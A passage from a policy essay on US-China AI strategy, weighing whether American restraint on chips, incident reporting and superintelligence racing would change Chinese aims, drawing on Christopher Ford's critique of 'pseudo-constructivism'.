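Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, avoids the problem by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The statement VOA quotes sets no condition about China. But she does not speak for the government, and Chinese officials presumably pay more attention to Trump, who has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

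### What critics of restraint get right

A hostile China might exploit American restraint. The example counts this as a loss of 10, which is why firmness is better there when aims are fixed. The United States can reduce the danger by choosing forms of restraint that would do it less harm if China abused them. If the loss were 7 instead of 10, the expected loss from restraint would be 2.8, less than the 3.6 from firmness, even if American conduct had no effect on China's aims. An incident channel limits the harm because Americans could stop trusting it if China sent false reports, whereas the most advanced chips can't be taken back once sold. However, restraint that risks less is also weaker evidence of American aims, so a government that wants to be believed has to accept some risk.

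Chinese officials may also discount friendly words that no material change supports. In Shenzhen, Xi said that concrete action was the key to keeping up the momentum. Friendly words alone are weak evidence of a state's aims, but they can help explain an action. If American officials meant the November rules only to keep computing power from China's army, they would lose nothing by saying so and listing the uses they do not object to.

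Christopher Ford, a senior arms control official in the first Trump administration, raised a broader objection in *To Tango Alone* (Ford, 2020). He accused post-Cold War Western leaders of "pseudo-constructivism", arguing that they understood that people make the world of states but wrongly concluded that they could remake it as they wished. President Barack Obama, for instance, promised in 2009 to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in American strategy and urged others to do the same, but Russia and China kept modernising their arsenals.

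Ford thought American policy on China had suffered from the same mistake. Specialists used to say that the surest way to make China an antagonist was to think of it as one, and they told people who disagreed to keep quiet in case the prophecy fulfilled itself. But other countries also "get a vote", as Ford put it, and the Communist Party was meanwhile cultivating its own story, in which China returns to its rightful place at the centre of world affairs.

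Ford's objection is the best of them, partly because he accepts much of constructivism. He thinks its careless users forgot that social construction takes more than one party. His warning is important for anyone who expects softer American language to make China friendlier, because China built up its forces throughout the decades when Western governments were welcoming it into the world economy.

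But Ford also wrote that Western triumphalism had irritated Beijing and Moscow and helped goad them into challenging the West, although he thought they would probably have done much of this anyway. If he is right, Western conduct did affect their behavior, and the specialists were wrong mainly about the size and direction of the effect.

His warning applies equally to people who expect pressure to transform a rival. As Rendall and colleagues read it, Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would then intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow its government. China's response would also affect whether that worked. Ford advised competing and cooperating at the same time, and expecting surprises. Xiao also wants the two countries to do both, though she and Ford would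 surely disagree about how much of each.

### Beijing's choices

Chinese officials face the same decision about the United States. They do not know whether it wants safety or dominance, and their own firmness may affect which it wants. Restricting rare earths probably won them some American concessions, but it also gave a strong argument to Americans who want to stop depending on China. And when Chinese commentators treat an American request for talks as a sign of fear, the Americans who made it will find it harder to ask again.

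China probably has more to lose from a mistaken first step, because it is behind in advanced chips and might never catch up if the United States exploited its restraint. This is a good reason for the United States to move first, but the weaker side can also do so, as Gorbachev did. China could take some steps without giving up any chips, such as publicly stating that it has no programme to reach superintelligence first, if that is true, and letting foreign experts examine how the state allocates computing power.

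Beijing could also agree with Washington on what counts as an incident, and then report one of its own. An honest account of an embarrassing failure in a Chinese laboratory would be more convincing than another joint statement, because a government secretly racing would not want to reveal what its systems could do. American officials could also send the first report.

Ford's critique applies to Beijing at least as well as to Washington. He described a Confucian tradition, the "rectification of names", in which the name of a role carries its duties, as "father" does. He thought China's leaders had combined this with a Communist habit of controlling how people describe things, and had great faith in the results. That faith may partly explain why they promote "strategic stability". But they can't make the United States accept the role by repeating the phrase, and American officials will compare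 the phrase with what China does elsewhere.

According to the essay that Minval Politika summarises, Beijing will probably use the thaw to take a harder line with Japan and the Philippines, both American allies. If it does, Americans who suspected in May that Xi was only buying time will think they were right, whatever he intended then.
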